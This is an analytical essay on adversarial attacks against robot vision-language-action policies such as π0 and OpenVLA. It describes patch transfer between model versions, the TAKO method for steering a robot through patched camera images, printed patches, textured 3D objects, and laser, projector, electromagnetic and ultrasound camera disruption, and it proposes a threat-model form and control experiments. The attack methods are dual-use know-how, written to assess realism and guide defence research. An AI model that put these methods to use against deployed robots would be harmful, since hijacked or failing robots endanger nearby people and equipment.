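The transferred patches measured 64 pixels in both columns, while the other two patches on π0 measured 32.

### A practical attack that needs the right weights

A patch computed on π0 was hardly more effective against π0.5 than random pixels. R, the share of an attack's effect that survives transfer, is (8.9 − 6.5)/(99.3 − 6.5), or about 0.03. A 32-pixel patch did even worse, at 0.4%. From π0.5 to π0, R is roughly 0.2, and probably a little less, because a random 64-pixel patch might do more damage to π0 than the 32-pixel one in the table.

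Tae and Lee conclude that an effective attack needs gradients from the deployed policy and can't simply be transferred to another model version. Yet they call the threat model "practical" in their introduction because the attacker needs no access to the weights at deployment. The attacker still needs the weights earlier, to prepare the patch offline. Both statements hold for a robot that runs a checkpoint the attacker can download. All the victims in the experiments were such checkpoints, public versions of π0 and π0.5 fine-tuned for LIBERO.

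The transfer results weaken the claim that the attack is practical against a robot with private weights. They also give owners a reason to update to new model versions, since a patch printed for the old version may stop working. But they don't establish that attackers need the deployed policy. π0 and π0.5 are separate generations, and a company's private version of π0.5 may resemble the public π0.5 much more closely than π0 does.

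An attack built on a public base checkpoint may or may not transfer to a private model fine-tuned from it. DRIFT exploits how one particular denoising network uses the image features, and fine-tuning for a new robot may change that network more than the vision encoder. However, DRIFT has a much larger effect to begin with than EDPA, whose patches from π0's base model were barely more effective than random pixels, so DRIFT could weaken more and still work. None of these studies tested a first-step patch from a public base checkpoint on a version fine-tuned for a different robot.

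## How a perturbation reaches the robot's camera

An attacker with the right weights can compute which changes to an image would disrupt a robot, but still has to get those changes into the images the policy receives. The attacker can edit the images after the camera has taken them, put a printed pattern or a specially coloured object in view, or disturb the camera with light, sound or electromagnetic interference.

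A "patch" can be an edit to the images or a physical object. In the attack Lu and colleagues define, the adversary "tampers with this stream" of images. Their patch takes a new random position and angle in each frame, so it could not be a physical sheet of paper. Tae and Lee give the size of DRIFT's patch in centimetres, but they pasted it into simulated images.

| Delivery | Contact with the robot | Does the pattern change with the scene? | Can the attacker switch it on and off? |
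|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the image stream | software or a device between the camera and the policy | it can, if the attacker also has the live images | yes |
| Printed patch | someone puts it in view | no | only by covering or removing it |
| Textured object | the robot has to handle the object | no | no |
| Disturbing the camera | equipment near the robot | it doesn't need to | yes |

Some of the strongest attacks work only through the image stream. Chen and colleagues' online attack computes a new perturbation for every frame, and Pan and colleagues' TPCA computes one every time the policy replans.

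### Steering a robot through its image stream

*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* presents TAKO, which lets an attacker drive someone else's robot to a place they choose. The researchers could not get useful actions for a patch to reproduce by moving the policy's goal and recording what it did. The policy had trained on a single fixed goal, so its actions hardly changed when the goal moved.

TAKO instead uses one patch for each of four directions. To make a patch, the attacker maximises

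J(δ) = s · average of a_d(o, δ)

where δ is the patch, o an observation and a_d the movement along axis d that the policy predicts with the patch in view. The sign s is +1 or −1, for the two directions along the axis. The average covers every action in the chunk and many stored camera frames, usually 1,000. Even with gradients through the whole denoising chain, one patch takes only about ten minutes on a data-centre graphics card.

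During the attack, an operator watches the robot and holds down a key for the direction they want. Software adds the matching patch to the centre of each image before the policy receives it. The patch covers a quarter of the image and can change each pixel value by up to 64 out of 255. The operator can choose a different patch each time the policy replans.

Four researchers acted as operators, and each made ten attempts at every task. The third column shows how often, on stored frames, a patch moved the flow-matching policies' predicted actions in the intended direction.

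| Task | Setting | Correct direction (%) | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | simulation | 99 | 40 of 40 |
| Delivering a package by drone | simulation | 100 | 40 of 40 |
| Moving through a room | simulation | 70 | 40 of 40 |
| Driving along a corridor | physical wheeled robot | 97 | 40 of 40 |

The patches that copied actions for a moved goal succeeded in none of 40 attempts at any task. Even with 40 successes in 40 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 91%, and the operators were researchers rather than first-time users. But the result is strong, especially in the simulated room, where the patches gave the wrong direction on almost a third of frames. The operator could see the robot turn the wrong way and press another key.

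Steering also requires changing the actions by a large enough amount. In the block task, a patch covering 3% of the image moved the actions in the right direction on 79% of frames, but too little for an operator to steer. With a patch covering 11%, the operator could steer but had difficulty pushing the block to a chosen place. With the full-sized patch, the operator could steer and push the block to a chosen place.

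The corridor robot was physical, but the patch existed only in its image data. A printed version would be hard to make. It would have to be attached to the camera to stay in the centre of the moving robot's view, and the attacker couldn't switch it remotely there. The digital patch also lets the scene show through, which a sheet of paper would not. The researchers acknowledge that TAKO relies on white-box access and digital injection, and leave physical patches to future work.

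### Why not command the robot directly?

The corridor robot sent its camera images over a wireless link to a workstation, which ran the policy and converted its output into wheel velocities. An intruder who could rewrite images on the workstation would be very close to the point where the velocity commands are produced, so TAKO may let them do little that they couldn't do by forging a command.

An attacker who can alter the robot's images can't always control its motors. A supplier or technician who tampers with a camera, or fits a device to its cable, can change what the camera sends but has no connection to the wheels or arm. Software permissions can also separate the two, for instance by letting a video compression program publish images but not movement commands. With remote inference, an intruder might be able to change images on their way to the server even if the robot rejects any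 action chunk that the server hasn't signed.

Even then, an attacker who only wants the robot to fail doesn't need gradients and can freeze the video, black it out or replay an old recording. Gradients are worth using to steer the robot or hide the attack, though TAKO's visible patches are harder to hide than a faint perturbation would be.

Digital injection is a realistic assumption only if a paper can explain how the attacker controls the images without also controlling the robot.

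### What changes when a patch is printed

A printed patch needs no access to the software, but the attacker loses control over how it appears in the image. For a small flat patch near the centre of the view,

share of the image ∝ cos θ / d²

where d is its distance from the camera and θ is the angle by which it turns away. Suppose a patch fills 5% of a 224 by 224 image when it faces the camera, which makes it about 50 pixels wide. Turning it by 60 degrees halves its share to 2.5%, and doubling the distance as well leaves about 0.6%. A camera fixed above a table avoids most of this variation, but a camera on the robot's wrist sees the table from a new angle all the time. A sticker on the gripper would stay in roughly the same part of the wrist camera's view, but somebody would have to touch the robot to put it there.

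The robot's arm can also hide a real patch, whereas software usually draws a pasted patch on top of everything else. A printer may not reproduce the patch's colours exactly, and glare, shadows and the camera's automatic exposure change them further.

Researchers prepare for these changes with a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker maximises

average over g of L(g(x, δ))

where x is the scene, δ the pattern, L the damage, and g a random change such as a rotation, a different viewing distance or brighter light. The resulting pattern works reasonably well across many views, although it may be weaker in the ideal one. It helps only with the kinds of change that the attacker thought to include.

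### Printed patches and moving arms

Taowen Wang, Cheng Han and colleagues (2025) introduced UADA, the attack that maximises the error in a policy's actions, in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They made OpenVLA fail in up to 100% of simulated runs, but on a physical UR10e arm their patch caused just over 43% of 100 attempts to fail. They used only tasks that the policy could complete without a patch, such as putting a carrot on a plate or turning a pot upright.

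The physical arm's view came from one fixed webcam, and Taowen Wang and colleagues used the patch without further adaptation. In the LIBERO simulator, the patch stayed at the same pixel coordinates throughout each suite of tasks, clear of the robot and the objects. Some of the results they label "physical" also come from LIBERO, where they tested patches computed from recordings of real robots.

Another team, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues, did much better with a printed patch, in the attack where the attacker sees only the opening frames of a run. They mounted an 18-centimetre square patch on a rigid stand, roughly facing a camera above the workspace. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. Each figure comes from 50 runs on a moving arm. The patch removed more than four fifths of the successes, about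 twice the share that the other team's patch removed.

Much of that difference could come from the placement. A large square facing a fixed camera avoids most of the viewpoint problem, but anyone in the room would notice it. Neither team reports testing a random patch on the physical arm, so we don't know how much of the effect comes from the pattern itself.

In the second study, computing a patch from 30 opening frames took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics card, and printing would take longer, so the robot would probably have finished the task by then. The attacker would therefore have to watch one run and place the patch before a later run of the same task. That could work well in a factory, where a robot repeats one job all day, but much less well in a home.

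OpenVLA outputs tokens, so neither experiment tested a denoising policy. Huang and colleagues also printed a patch for their TRAP attack. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a single physical patch intended to transfer between different kinds of policy. Moving the patch within the scene changes which object the robot fails to handle, so the attacker can switch targets without computing a new patch.

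### Colouring the object itself

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) puts the pattern on the surface of the object the robot has to handle. Because the pattern wraps around the whole object, it is visible from most angles, whereas a flat patch on a table looks narrow from the side.

The attacker needs to know how each colour on the object affects the robot's actions, but LIBERO's simulator can't pass gradients back to an object's surface. *Tex3D* therefore draws the object in a second graphics program that can pass them back. It matches the simulator's object position, camera and lighting, then inserts the object into the simulator's picture of the background. The attacker optimises a colour for each vertex of the object's 3D mesh, and the program blends the colours between vertices, which keeps the pattern smooth.

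The attack gives more weight to frames where the scene changes quickly. In one example, the moment of grasping received a weight of 0.90, compared with 0.20 at the start. Weighting frames this way raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 88%, from 82% with equal weights.

The table shows average failure rates in per cent on LIBERO. The last column gives the rates for textures computed on the other policy in the same family, such as π0.5 when the victim is π0.

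| Victim | Ordinary object | Random texture | Texture computed on the victim | Texture computed on the related policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1 | 31.1 | 88.1 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 6.5 | 76.0 | 66.7 |
| π0 | 4.6 | 10.7 | 71.8 | 60.6 |
| π0.5 | 2.8 | 7.4 | 69.3 | 54.8 |

The attack transfers well between denoising policies. R, the share of its effect that survives transfer, was about 0.8 in both directions between π0 and π0.5. With DRIFT's patch, R was roughly 0.2 in one direction and 0.03 in the other. Even textures computed on OpenVLA made π0 fail in 40% of runs and π0.5 in 32%. These results count against Tae and Lee's conclusion that an effective attack needs gradients from the deployed policy.

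The position of the pattern may explain the difference. A texture covers the object that every policy has to find, so it can cause failures by making that object hard to recognise. DRIFT's small patch sits on the gripper, away from the object, and its effect may depend more on the details of one policy. However, all the policies were trained on LIBERO's tasks, and an attacker targeting a private robot may not know which objects it handles or how they look in its camera images.

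In a physical test, a Franka arm picked up and placed 3D-printed versions of the objects, with 100 attempts per task. About 67% of attempts with the adversarial objects failed, compared with 41% to 51% for flat patches and 50% to 57% for flat patches prepared with expectation over transformation. The 67% includes any failures that would have happened with ordinary objects, so the difference from flat patches is more informative than the 67% alone. In simulation, changing the camera angle cut the failure rate with the flat patch from 100% to 67%, while the rate with the textured object stayed above 80%.

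An attacker may be able to put a textured object in front of the robot's camera without visiting the robot. If the robot sorts parcels, for example, the attacker could mail a parcel with the texture on it. The attacker would still need to know the robot's task and have a suitable model to compute the texture on.

### Disturbing the camera

An attacker can interfere with a camera without knowing anything about the policy. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Menace*, tested six ways of doing so:

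- A laser shone into the lens overwhelms the light sensor.
- A projector casts false images onto the scene or the lens.
- A rapidly flickering laser draws coloured stripes, because the sensor reads the image line by line.
- Electromagnetic interference with the camera's data connection also produces stripes.
- Stronger interference of the same kind can join parts of different frames together.
- Ultrasound shakes the motion sensor in a stabilised camera, which then blurs the image by correcting for movement that never happened.

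All six need equipment near the robot, but not gradients or access to its software. The attacker doesn't have to recompute anything when the scene changes and can turn the interference off afterwards.

The team simulated each attack in LIBERO, then ran it on a Franka arm with two cameras. The table shows π0's results, with the simulated figures averaged over the four suites at the highest intensity.

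| Attack | Success in simulation (%) | Successes on the physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 53 | 0 of 10 |
| Light projection | 91 | 1 of 10 |
| Laser stripes | 76 | 3 of 10 |
| Electromagnetic stripes | 93 | 6 of 10 |
| Joined frames | 76 | 0 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 61 | 1 of 10 |

In *Phantom Menace*, light projection hardly affected the simulated robot running π0 but stopped the real one almost every time, even though the paper reports "strong alignment" between simulation and reality. Simulation overstated the effect of Taowen Wang and colleagues' patch and understated the effect of light projection, so it isn't a safe upper limit on what a physical attack can do.

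One possible reason is that the researchers fine-tuned the real arm's policy on one hour of recordings of a single kind of task. This may have left it fragile, like the policies that Guo and colleagues trained on few demonstrations. The physical and simulated attacks may also have differed in strength, and ten attempts per attack give only a rough estimate.

The results also show that keeping weights private gives little protection against this kind of attack. The real arm ran fine-tuned policies that the attacker was assumed to know nothing about, and π0-FAST, which outputs tokens, failed every attempt under all six attacks.

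Adding images with simulated attacks to the training data raised OpenVLA's success under medium ultrasound blur from almost zero to 44%. π0 gained less because it already coped well in simulation. This defence was tested only in the simulator.

### When the robot can recover

Because a robot replans from new images, it can correct an error once the perturbation leaves its view. Suppose each disturbed chunk moves the gripper 2 centimetres off course, and each undisturbed chunk halves any existing error. Ten disturbed chunks in a row put the gripper 20 centimetres off. If disturbed and undisturbed chunks alternate, the error never exceeds 4 centimetres. A patch that the arm hides half the time could therefore do much less than half as much damage as one that stays in view.

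Xiaofei Wang and colleagues saw this kind of recovery in simulation. An older patch attack pushed the robot off course only briefly, and the robot usually returned to the task, while their own patch kept diverting it. The robot also recovered more often in LIBERO's Spatial suite, where the movements are short and tightly constrained.

A policy can recover from a brief perturbation only if the resulting mistake is reversible. If the perturbation opens the gripper and drops an object onto a hard floor, later clean images can't undo the drop. An attacker who can switch the perturbation on and off, through the image stream or with a laser, can wait for such a moment. An attacker can't time a printed patch this way, though its position may limit it to the camera's view during one stage of the task.

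Safety systems outside the policy can limit the harm. The corridor robot in TAKO's physical test had a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The lidar fed an emergency stop, not the policy, so a false camera image could send the robot to the wrong place without disabling the stop. Taowen Wang and colleagues list other common measures, including limits on speed and force, no-entry zones, and systems that react after a collision. Most existing work on such measures deals with accidents, not attacks.

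These systems protect people and equipment better than they protect the task. An emergency stop doesn't detect that the robot has picked up the wrong bottle, and an attacker who wants to halt a production line may want to trigger one. These systems also don't prevent all physical damage. In *Phantom Menace*, attacks on a real arm made the gripper drop objects and collide with its surroundings.

### From laboratory robots to products

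The next table shows how each team obtained its results and what it compared them with.

| Study | Setting | How the perturbation reached the policy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKO, direction test | stored frames | digital overlay | the same frames without a patch |
| TAKO, three tasks | simulation | digital overlay | patches that copy actions for a moved goal |
| TAKO, corridor | moving robot | digital overlay | patches that copy actions for a moved goal |
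| Taowen Wang and colleagues | simulation | pasted pixels | random patch |
| Taowen Wang and colleagues | moving arm | physical patch | tasks the policy could already do |
| Xiaofei Wang and colleagues | moving arm | printed patch | no patch |
| *Tex3D* | simulation | coloured object | random texture |
| *Tex3D* | moving arm | 3D-printed object | flat patches |
| *Phantom Menace* | simulation | simulated interference | no interference |
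| *Phantom Menace* | moving arm | real light, sound and interference | no interference |

All the moving robots ran policies that researchers had set up for the experiment. A commercial product may process images differently, use earlier images as well as the current one, or check the policy's output, and any of these could change the result.

Researchers have tested adversarial traffic signs on commercial products as well as laboratory models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs, made without access to the car's model, consistently fooled one commercial car's recognition system in real driving. When researchers later tested published attacks on commercial traffic-sign systems on a larger scale, some worked every time against particular functions of particular systems. However, these attacks did not generalise, and overall success was much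 lower than the academic results had suggested.

The researchers identified one likely cause in a feature they call spatial memorisation, which lets a car remember a sign and where it stood. Suppose a sticker hides a stop sign in 90% of frames, independently each time. A system that judges each frame separately misses the sign in all of those frames, but one that remembers signs needs to recognise it only once. The chance that the sticker hides the sign in 20 consecutive frames is about 12%. Real neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the memory helps less than this.

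π0 takes only the current images, and the policies in TAKO's experiments take between two and four frames, so neither has a comparable memory. A patch that works in most frames may therefore be enough against them. A manufacturer could add a memory of where objects were before the patch appeared, but it would help little if the patch was already there when the robot started work.

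## How to state a threat model so that its realism can be judged

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Many papers on robot policies give theirs in a sentence or two. Chen and colleagues, for example, assume "access to some diffusion policy network". Their online attack also requires every live camera image, the ability to alter all of them, and enough time to do so before the robot acts on them. To judge whether the attack could happen to a particular robot, a reader has to collect these requirements from the rest of the paper.

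### What existing guidance asks for

The NIST taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by when they happen in the model's life and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. It divides the attacker's goals into disrupting a service, making it produce wrong outputs, and extracting private information. According to the taxonomy, results on defences are "routinely incomparable" because papers start from different assumptions and use different methods.

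These categories are too coarse for robots. A dropped bottle and a crushed hand would both count as wrong outputs. Editing the video and putting a sticker on the gripper both count as control of the test data, although they need very different access. Vassilev and colleagues also leave ordinary hacking to other taxonomies and set aside how an organisation should weigh its risks. A robot's owner has to compare the risk from a printed patch with the risk from a flaw in the robot's Bluetooth, and the taxonomy doesn't help with that.

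*ATLAS* (2020), which the American non-profit MITRE still updates, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. These include finding out which model a victim uses, obtaining a similar model as a stand-in, computing an attack on the stand-in, and checking offline that the attack works. MITRE notes that organisations often train open-source architectures further on private data, as a company does when it fine-tunes a public robot policy.

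Each technique has a maturity label. "Realized" means attackers have used it in real incidents, "Demonstrated" means somebody has shown it on a realistic system, and "Feasible" means it has worked in research. In the July 2026 release, changing an input by hand is "Realized", optimising it with full access to the model is "Demonstrated", and using an off-the-shelf pretrained model as a stand-in is only "Feasible". The labels apply to AI systems in general, so they don't measure the risk to robots.

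MITRE treats access to a model as a range, from full knowledge of its internals to access to the place where it collects data. A threat model for a robot needs to list these two kinds of access separately, because an attacker can have either without the other.

Carlini and colleagues' guide to testing defences covers how hard a tester should attack, but not whether anyone could obtain a given robot's weights or put an image in front of its camera.

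### A form with nine fields

The following form combines this guidance with the questions that robots add:

- **Goal and harm:** what counts as success, and what damage does it do?
- **Checkpoint:** which exact weights does the attacker hold, and how do they differ from the robot's?
- **Sampler and preprocessing:** what does the attacker know about the denoising steps and about how the software resizes, crops or compresses images?
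- **Images and task data:** which camera frames and demonstrations does the attacker have, and from where?
- **Queries:** how often can the attacker try an input on the victim, and what comes back?
- **Changes:** what can the attacker alter, where and when?
- **Compute and time:** how long does the attack take to prepare, and does it have to keep up with the robot?
- **Defences:** which defences are running, and does the attacker know about them?
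- **Cheaper options:** what else could the same attacker do to cause the same harm?

An empty field usually means that the experiment gave the attacker whatever the attack needed.

If the attacker's goal is vague, "attack success" can cover very different events. Tae and Lee count as a success every run that the robot would normally have completed but didn't. In the five runs they examined closely, the arm moved 40.6 centimetres on average with the patch, further than without it, and kept its gripper shut. This motion is only a failed task in a simulator, but it could injure a person next to a real robot. An arm that froze in place would get the same score.

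"White-box access to π0" does not identify a checkpoint, because π0 has a base version and several fine-tuned ones. Even the right version may differ from the copy on the robot. Engineers often quantise a model to fit it onto a small computer, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a quantised model inherits the original's weaknesses and that the lower precision can add new ones. A patch computed on the published weights might work just as well on the quantised copy, but this needs to be tested.

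In the block-pushing task from *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, the attack didn't depend much on the sampler's settings. A patch worked about equally well with 3 denoising steps or 20. Patches optimised with a single step shifted the predicted motion only about a third as far, so the attacker had to use several steps but didn't need to know the exact number. Optimising over eight draws of the starting noise instead of one made no difference. Without tests like these, a reader can't tell whether an attack depends on settings that an outsider wouldn't know.

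Preprocessing is easier to overlook. The corridor robot's camera delivered 640-by-480-pixel frames, but the policy received 96-by-96-pixel images, and the researchers sized their patch for these smaller images. An attacker who had tampered with the camera would need a patch that survived the resizing.

A universal patch has to work in many scenes, so the attacker needs images of many scenes. If a paper doesn't mention where these images came from, they probably came from the victim's own cameras or training data. Xu and colleagues found that having images of the exact tasks mattered little for π0, but all their images came from the same simulator.

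A threat model that assumes the attacker can query the policy should state how many queries. Recent query-based attacks on image classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000, according to Vassilev and colleagues, while DURA's default setting used 204,800 for a patch against a robot policy. The threat model should also state who can see the queries. MITRE points out that the victim may be monitoring the interface, whereas an attacker with an offline copy can test an attack unobserved and then use it on many devices that run the same model.

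For a patch, the "changes" field has to include its position, because an attacker who can put a sticker somewhere in view may not be able to put it where it works. In the block-pushing task, a 32 by 32 pixel patch meant to push the motion to the right shifted it by 97 pixels when placed at the centre of the image, but by only 6 when placed in the top left corner.

Papers usually report computing time only for the final attack, such as the ten minutes for one of TAKO's patches. TAKO's experiments took about 60 hours on the same type of graphics card and 10 on another, and preliminary and discarded runs roughly tripled the total. Those hours include training the victim policies, so they overstate the computing time for the attack alone, but ten minutes understates the work of developing it. Anyone who later uses the published code needs much less time.

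Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access to include knowledge of any defences. In robotics papers, the term usually means access to the weights only. Tae and Lee's test with JPEG compression showed that the difference can be large.

The last field helps researchers avoid studying an attack that nobody would bother to use. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, which state agencies used for unemployment claims. Vassilev and colleagues report that people wore masks, submitted deepfakes, or used pictures and videos of somebody else. In a later fraud case, a man wore wigs. A robotics paper should name the crudest method its attacker could use instead of a white-box attack and explain what access to gradients adds.

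### Three published attacks on the form

The table shows the form filled in for DRIFT, for Chen and colleagues' online attack, and for TAKO, using statements from anywhere in the papers.

| Field | DRIFT | Chen and colleagues, online | TAKO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and harm | any task failure | task failure, through arbitrary or chosen wrong actions | robot goes where the operator wants |
| Checkpoint | exact; public π0 and π0.5 versions for LIBERO | exact; public Diffusion Policy checkpoints | exact; policies that the researchers trained or fine-tuned |
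| Sampler and preprocessing | known | known | known |
| Images and task data | 696 wrist-camera frames | every live frame from every camera | usually 1,000 training frames, plus a live view |
| Queries | unlimited on the attacker's own copy | unlimited on the attacker's own copy | unlimited on the attacker's own copy |
| Changes | fixed patch at one place in the wrist image | every pixel, by up to 3% of its range | a quarter of each frame, switched at will |
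| Compute and time | 500 rounds on one gaming card | 1.3 to 1.8 seconds per attack on one gaming card | about 10 minutes per patch |
| Defences | JPEG compression, in a separate test | none | none |
| Cheaper options | random patch as a control | random noise as a control | none |

All three papers are clear about the weights. Their formal threat models are much less clear about images and timing.

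In their threat model, Tae and Lee give the attacker the weights and one small patch over the gripper, but they don't mention images. To get the 696 frames, they ran the victim policy three times on each of the ten tasks in LIBERO's Spatial suite and saved the wrist camera's view whenever the policy computed a chunk. Anyone can do this in a public simulator. To attack a robot in use, someone would need recordings from its wrist camera or a close copy of its arm, gripper and camera mount.

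The patch also worked on the other three suites, so the attacker doesn't need images of the exact task. But all four suites show the same simulated arm through the same wrist camera, and the software pasted the patch at the same pixels before every run of the policy. The experiments don't show what happens if the attacker's camera sits at a slightly different angle from the victim's.

Chen and colleagues' online attack has a hidden speed requirement. A simulator pauses while the attacker computes each perturbation, but a physical arm keeps moving, so the perturbation would arrive more than a second late. A faster graphics card could reduce this lag. The attacker could also delay the video, which somebody might notice, or run fewer rounds of optimisation, which weakens the attack. The policy's success on Lift fell to 66% with 50 rounds but was still 94% with 10.

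The attack also covers every image that the policy uses. If a policy uses the last two frames from each of two cameras, the attacker has to read and alter four images at a time.

TAKO's operator has to see where the robot is going. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* makes this clear when it describes the method, but its formal threat model lists only access to the weights and the ability to overlay a patch. In the corridor test, the operator's screen showed the raw camera view, the patched image and the robot's status. An attacker would therefore have to either receive the video as well as alter it, or watch the robot directly.

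The researchers had the corridor robot's exact weights because they had trained its policy themselves, on 30 drives they had recorded. An outsider would not have had access to those weights. The experiment shows what someone with the weights could do, but not how an outsider would get them.

### Three invented robots

Three hypothetical robots serve as examples. A university laboratory's arm runs Physical Intelligence's public π0 checkpoint for DROID unchanged. A cosmetics firm runs its packing arm on π0.5, which it has fine-tuned on recordings of its own boxes, and keeps the weights private. A hotel's towel-folding robot uses a closed model on the supplier's server. In each case, the attacker is an outsider who wants the robot to fail without anyone noticing why.

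| Field | Laboratory arm | Packing arm | Towel robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights held | exact | public base only | none, or an older relative |
| Images held | public DROID recordings from similar arms | photographs of the boxes | photographs of the robot and towels |
| Queries | unlimited on own copy | none on the deployed policy | watching the robot fold |
| Way into the camera's view | a sticker, placed during a visit | a printed box sent by a supplier | a printed towel in the laundry basket |
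| Cheaper option | moving the camera | damaging the box | knotting the towel |

White-box access is a fair assumption for the laboratory arm if the attacker can find out which checkpoint it runs. A laboratory might publish that itself. Delivering the attack is harder, because the attacker has to put a sticker on the gripper without anyone seeing it. A visitor who has a minute alone with the arm could also nudge its camera out of place, which needs no computing and might look like an accident. DRIFT's near-perfect success rate can't be assumed for this arm without a new test, since it was measured on other checkpoints in a simulator.

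The threat model for the packing arm should give the attacker a related checkpoint. The attacker may learn from a conference talk or the company's website that the firm started from π0.5, and MITRE lists both as places where attackers look for this kind of information. But the attacker doesn't know whether the firm retrained the vision encoder, how it scales the actions, or what the boxes look like from the arm's camera. A paper could assume white-box access here only if it also assumes an insider or a theft, and it should then consider what else an insider could do.

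A guest can easily put a patterned towel in front of the towel robot, but doesn't have the policy's weights to design the pattern. The best available substitute might be a public policy from the same developer, and the guest can test a pattern only by sending it through the laundry. White-box access is realistic only for someone who works at the supplier or has broken into its servers, and that person could affect every robot the supplier serves without using a patterned towel.

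Labels such as "white-box" and "black-box" describe only access to the weights, which is largely independent of access to the camera's view. An attacker can easily get the laboratory's weights but would find it hard to reach its gripper unseen, while a guest can show the hotel's robot almost anything by putting it in the basket.

### A worked estimate

Someone who wants a rough number for many robots can combine the most important fields:

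P = d · [f · s_exact + (1 − f) · s_related]

P is the chance that an attack on a randomly chosen robot succeeds. The share of robots that run exactly the weights the attacker holds is f. The attack's success rate is s_exact on those robots and s_related on the rest, and d is the chance that the patch reaches the camera in working condition.

Suppose that f is 0.1 and d is 0.5. Both numbers are invented. For the success rates, take 0.998 on the exact weights and 0.09 on the others, from Tae and Lee's experiments. Then

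0.1 × 0.998 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.181, and 0.5 × 0.181 = 0.09.

The attack would succeed on about 9% of robots, even though the headline success rate is 99.8%.

The 0.09 is the success rate of a patch computed on π0 and used on π0.5, a separate generation, and it is only a stand-in. The estimate should use the success rate of a patch computed on a public base and used on a private version fine-tuned for another robot, but nobody has measured that. The two success rates in the estimate also come from different victims and patch sizes.

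The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the values above. The upper limit for related weights is roughly the failure rate that *Tex3D* reports for textures transferred from π0 to π0.5.

| Input | Range tried | Resulting estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of robots with the exact weights | 0 to 1 | 4.5 to 49.9 |
| Success on related weights | 0 to 0.55 | 5.0 to 29.7 |
| Chance that delivery works | 0.1 to 1 | 1.8 to 18.1 |
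| Success on the exact weights | 0.5 to 1 | 6.6 to 9.1 |

Over these ranges, the share of robots with the exact weights matters most, and no source reports it. The success rate on the exact weights, which papers usually report in their abstracts, matters least. This ranking would change if most robots ran published checkpoints, because s_exact would then account for most of the total. Delivery multiplies the whole total, so halving it halves the estimate.

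Random pixels would achieve part of the 9%. With the same invented shares, Tae and Lee's results for random patches on π0 and π0.5 give

0.5 × (0.1 × 0.037 + 0.9 × 0.065) = 0.031.

About a third of the estimated successes would therefore require no knowledge of any weights.

The formula also assumes that the attacker picks robots at random. An attacker who finds out which robots run the published weights can target only those, and the estimate for them is 0.5 × 0.998, or about 50%. For a robot known to run private weights, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.09, or 4.5%. An owner who knows which weights their robot runs should use the estimate for that case instead of the average.

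Delivery can also be partial, since a robot can recover while the patch is out of view. A careful estimate would replace d and the success rates with the measured success rate of a printed patch on a moving robot.

### Controls that test the assumptions

Each assumption on the form suggests an experiment that could show it to be wrong.

| Assumption | Control |
|---|---|
| The optimised pattern causes the damage | a random patch and an ordinary picture, with the same size and position |
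| The attacker's weights are close enough | the same patch on a quantised copy and on versions fine-tuned for other robots |
| The attacker doesn't need the exact sampler | preparing the patch with one sampler and step count, then running the policy with others |
| The attacker can get suitable images | preparing the patch with images from another arm, room or camera mount |
| The pattern reaches the policy intact | adding it before the software resizes and compresses the image, then printing it |
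| The attack is fast enough | letting the simulator run on while the attack computes |
| Defences don't stop it | repeating the attack with the defence on, once with and once without the attacker's knowledge |
| Gradients are worth the effort | covering the camera or freezing its video, and comparing the harm |

The random patch requires the least work of these controls, only one more set of runs, and should be standard, including in physical tests. Researchers should also compute several patches for each condition, because a single patch may be unusually effective or ineffective and give a misleading result, as UADA's could have done on π0.5.

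For the harm field, researchers could record collisions, dropped objects and contact forces alongside task failures. A simulator can measure all of these. The measurements would show whether an optimised patch is more dangerous than tape over the lens or only equally disruptive.

Policies with two cameras need a test that disturbs one camera's input and leaves the other clean, because the clean view may not protect the robot. Vassilev and colleagues caution that redundant inputs don't make a model robust by themselves, and that attacks on a single input can defeat models that combine several. They also want people who propose a defence to try to break it, and to report how much it reduces normal performance as well as how much it helps under attack.

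The most useful missing control is a patch computed on a public checkpoint and tested on a private version fine-tuned for a different robot. The drone in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* would be a convenient place to start. Its policy is NoMaD, a public navigation policy, fine-tuned on 100 of the paper's own demonstrations, and the paper computed its patches on the fine-tuned version. Computing another four patches on the public version should take less than an hour on one graphics card, and flying the drone with them would show how well the takeover works without access to the private weights.
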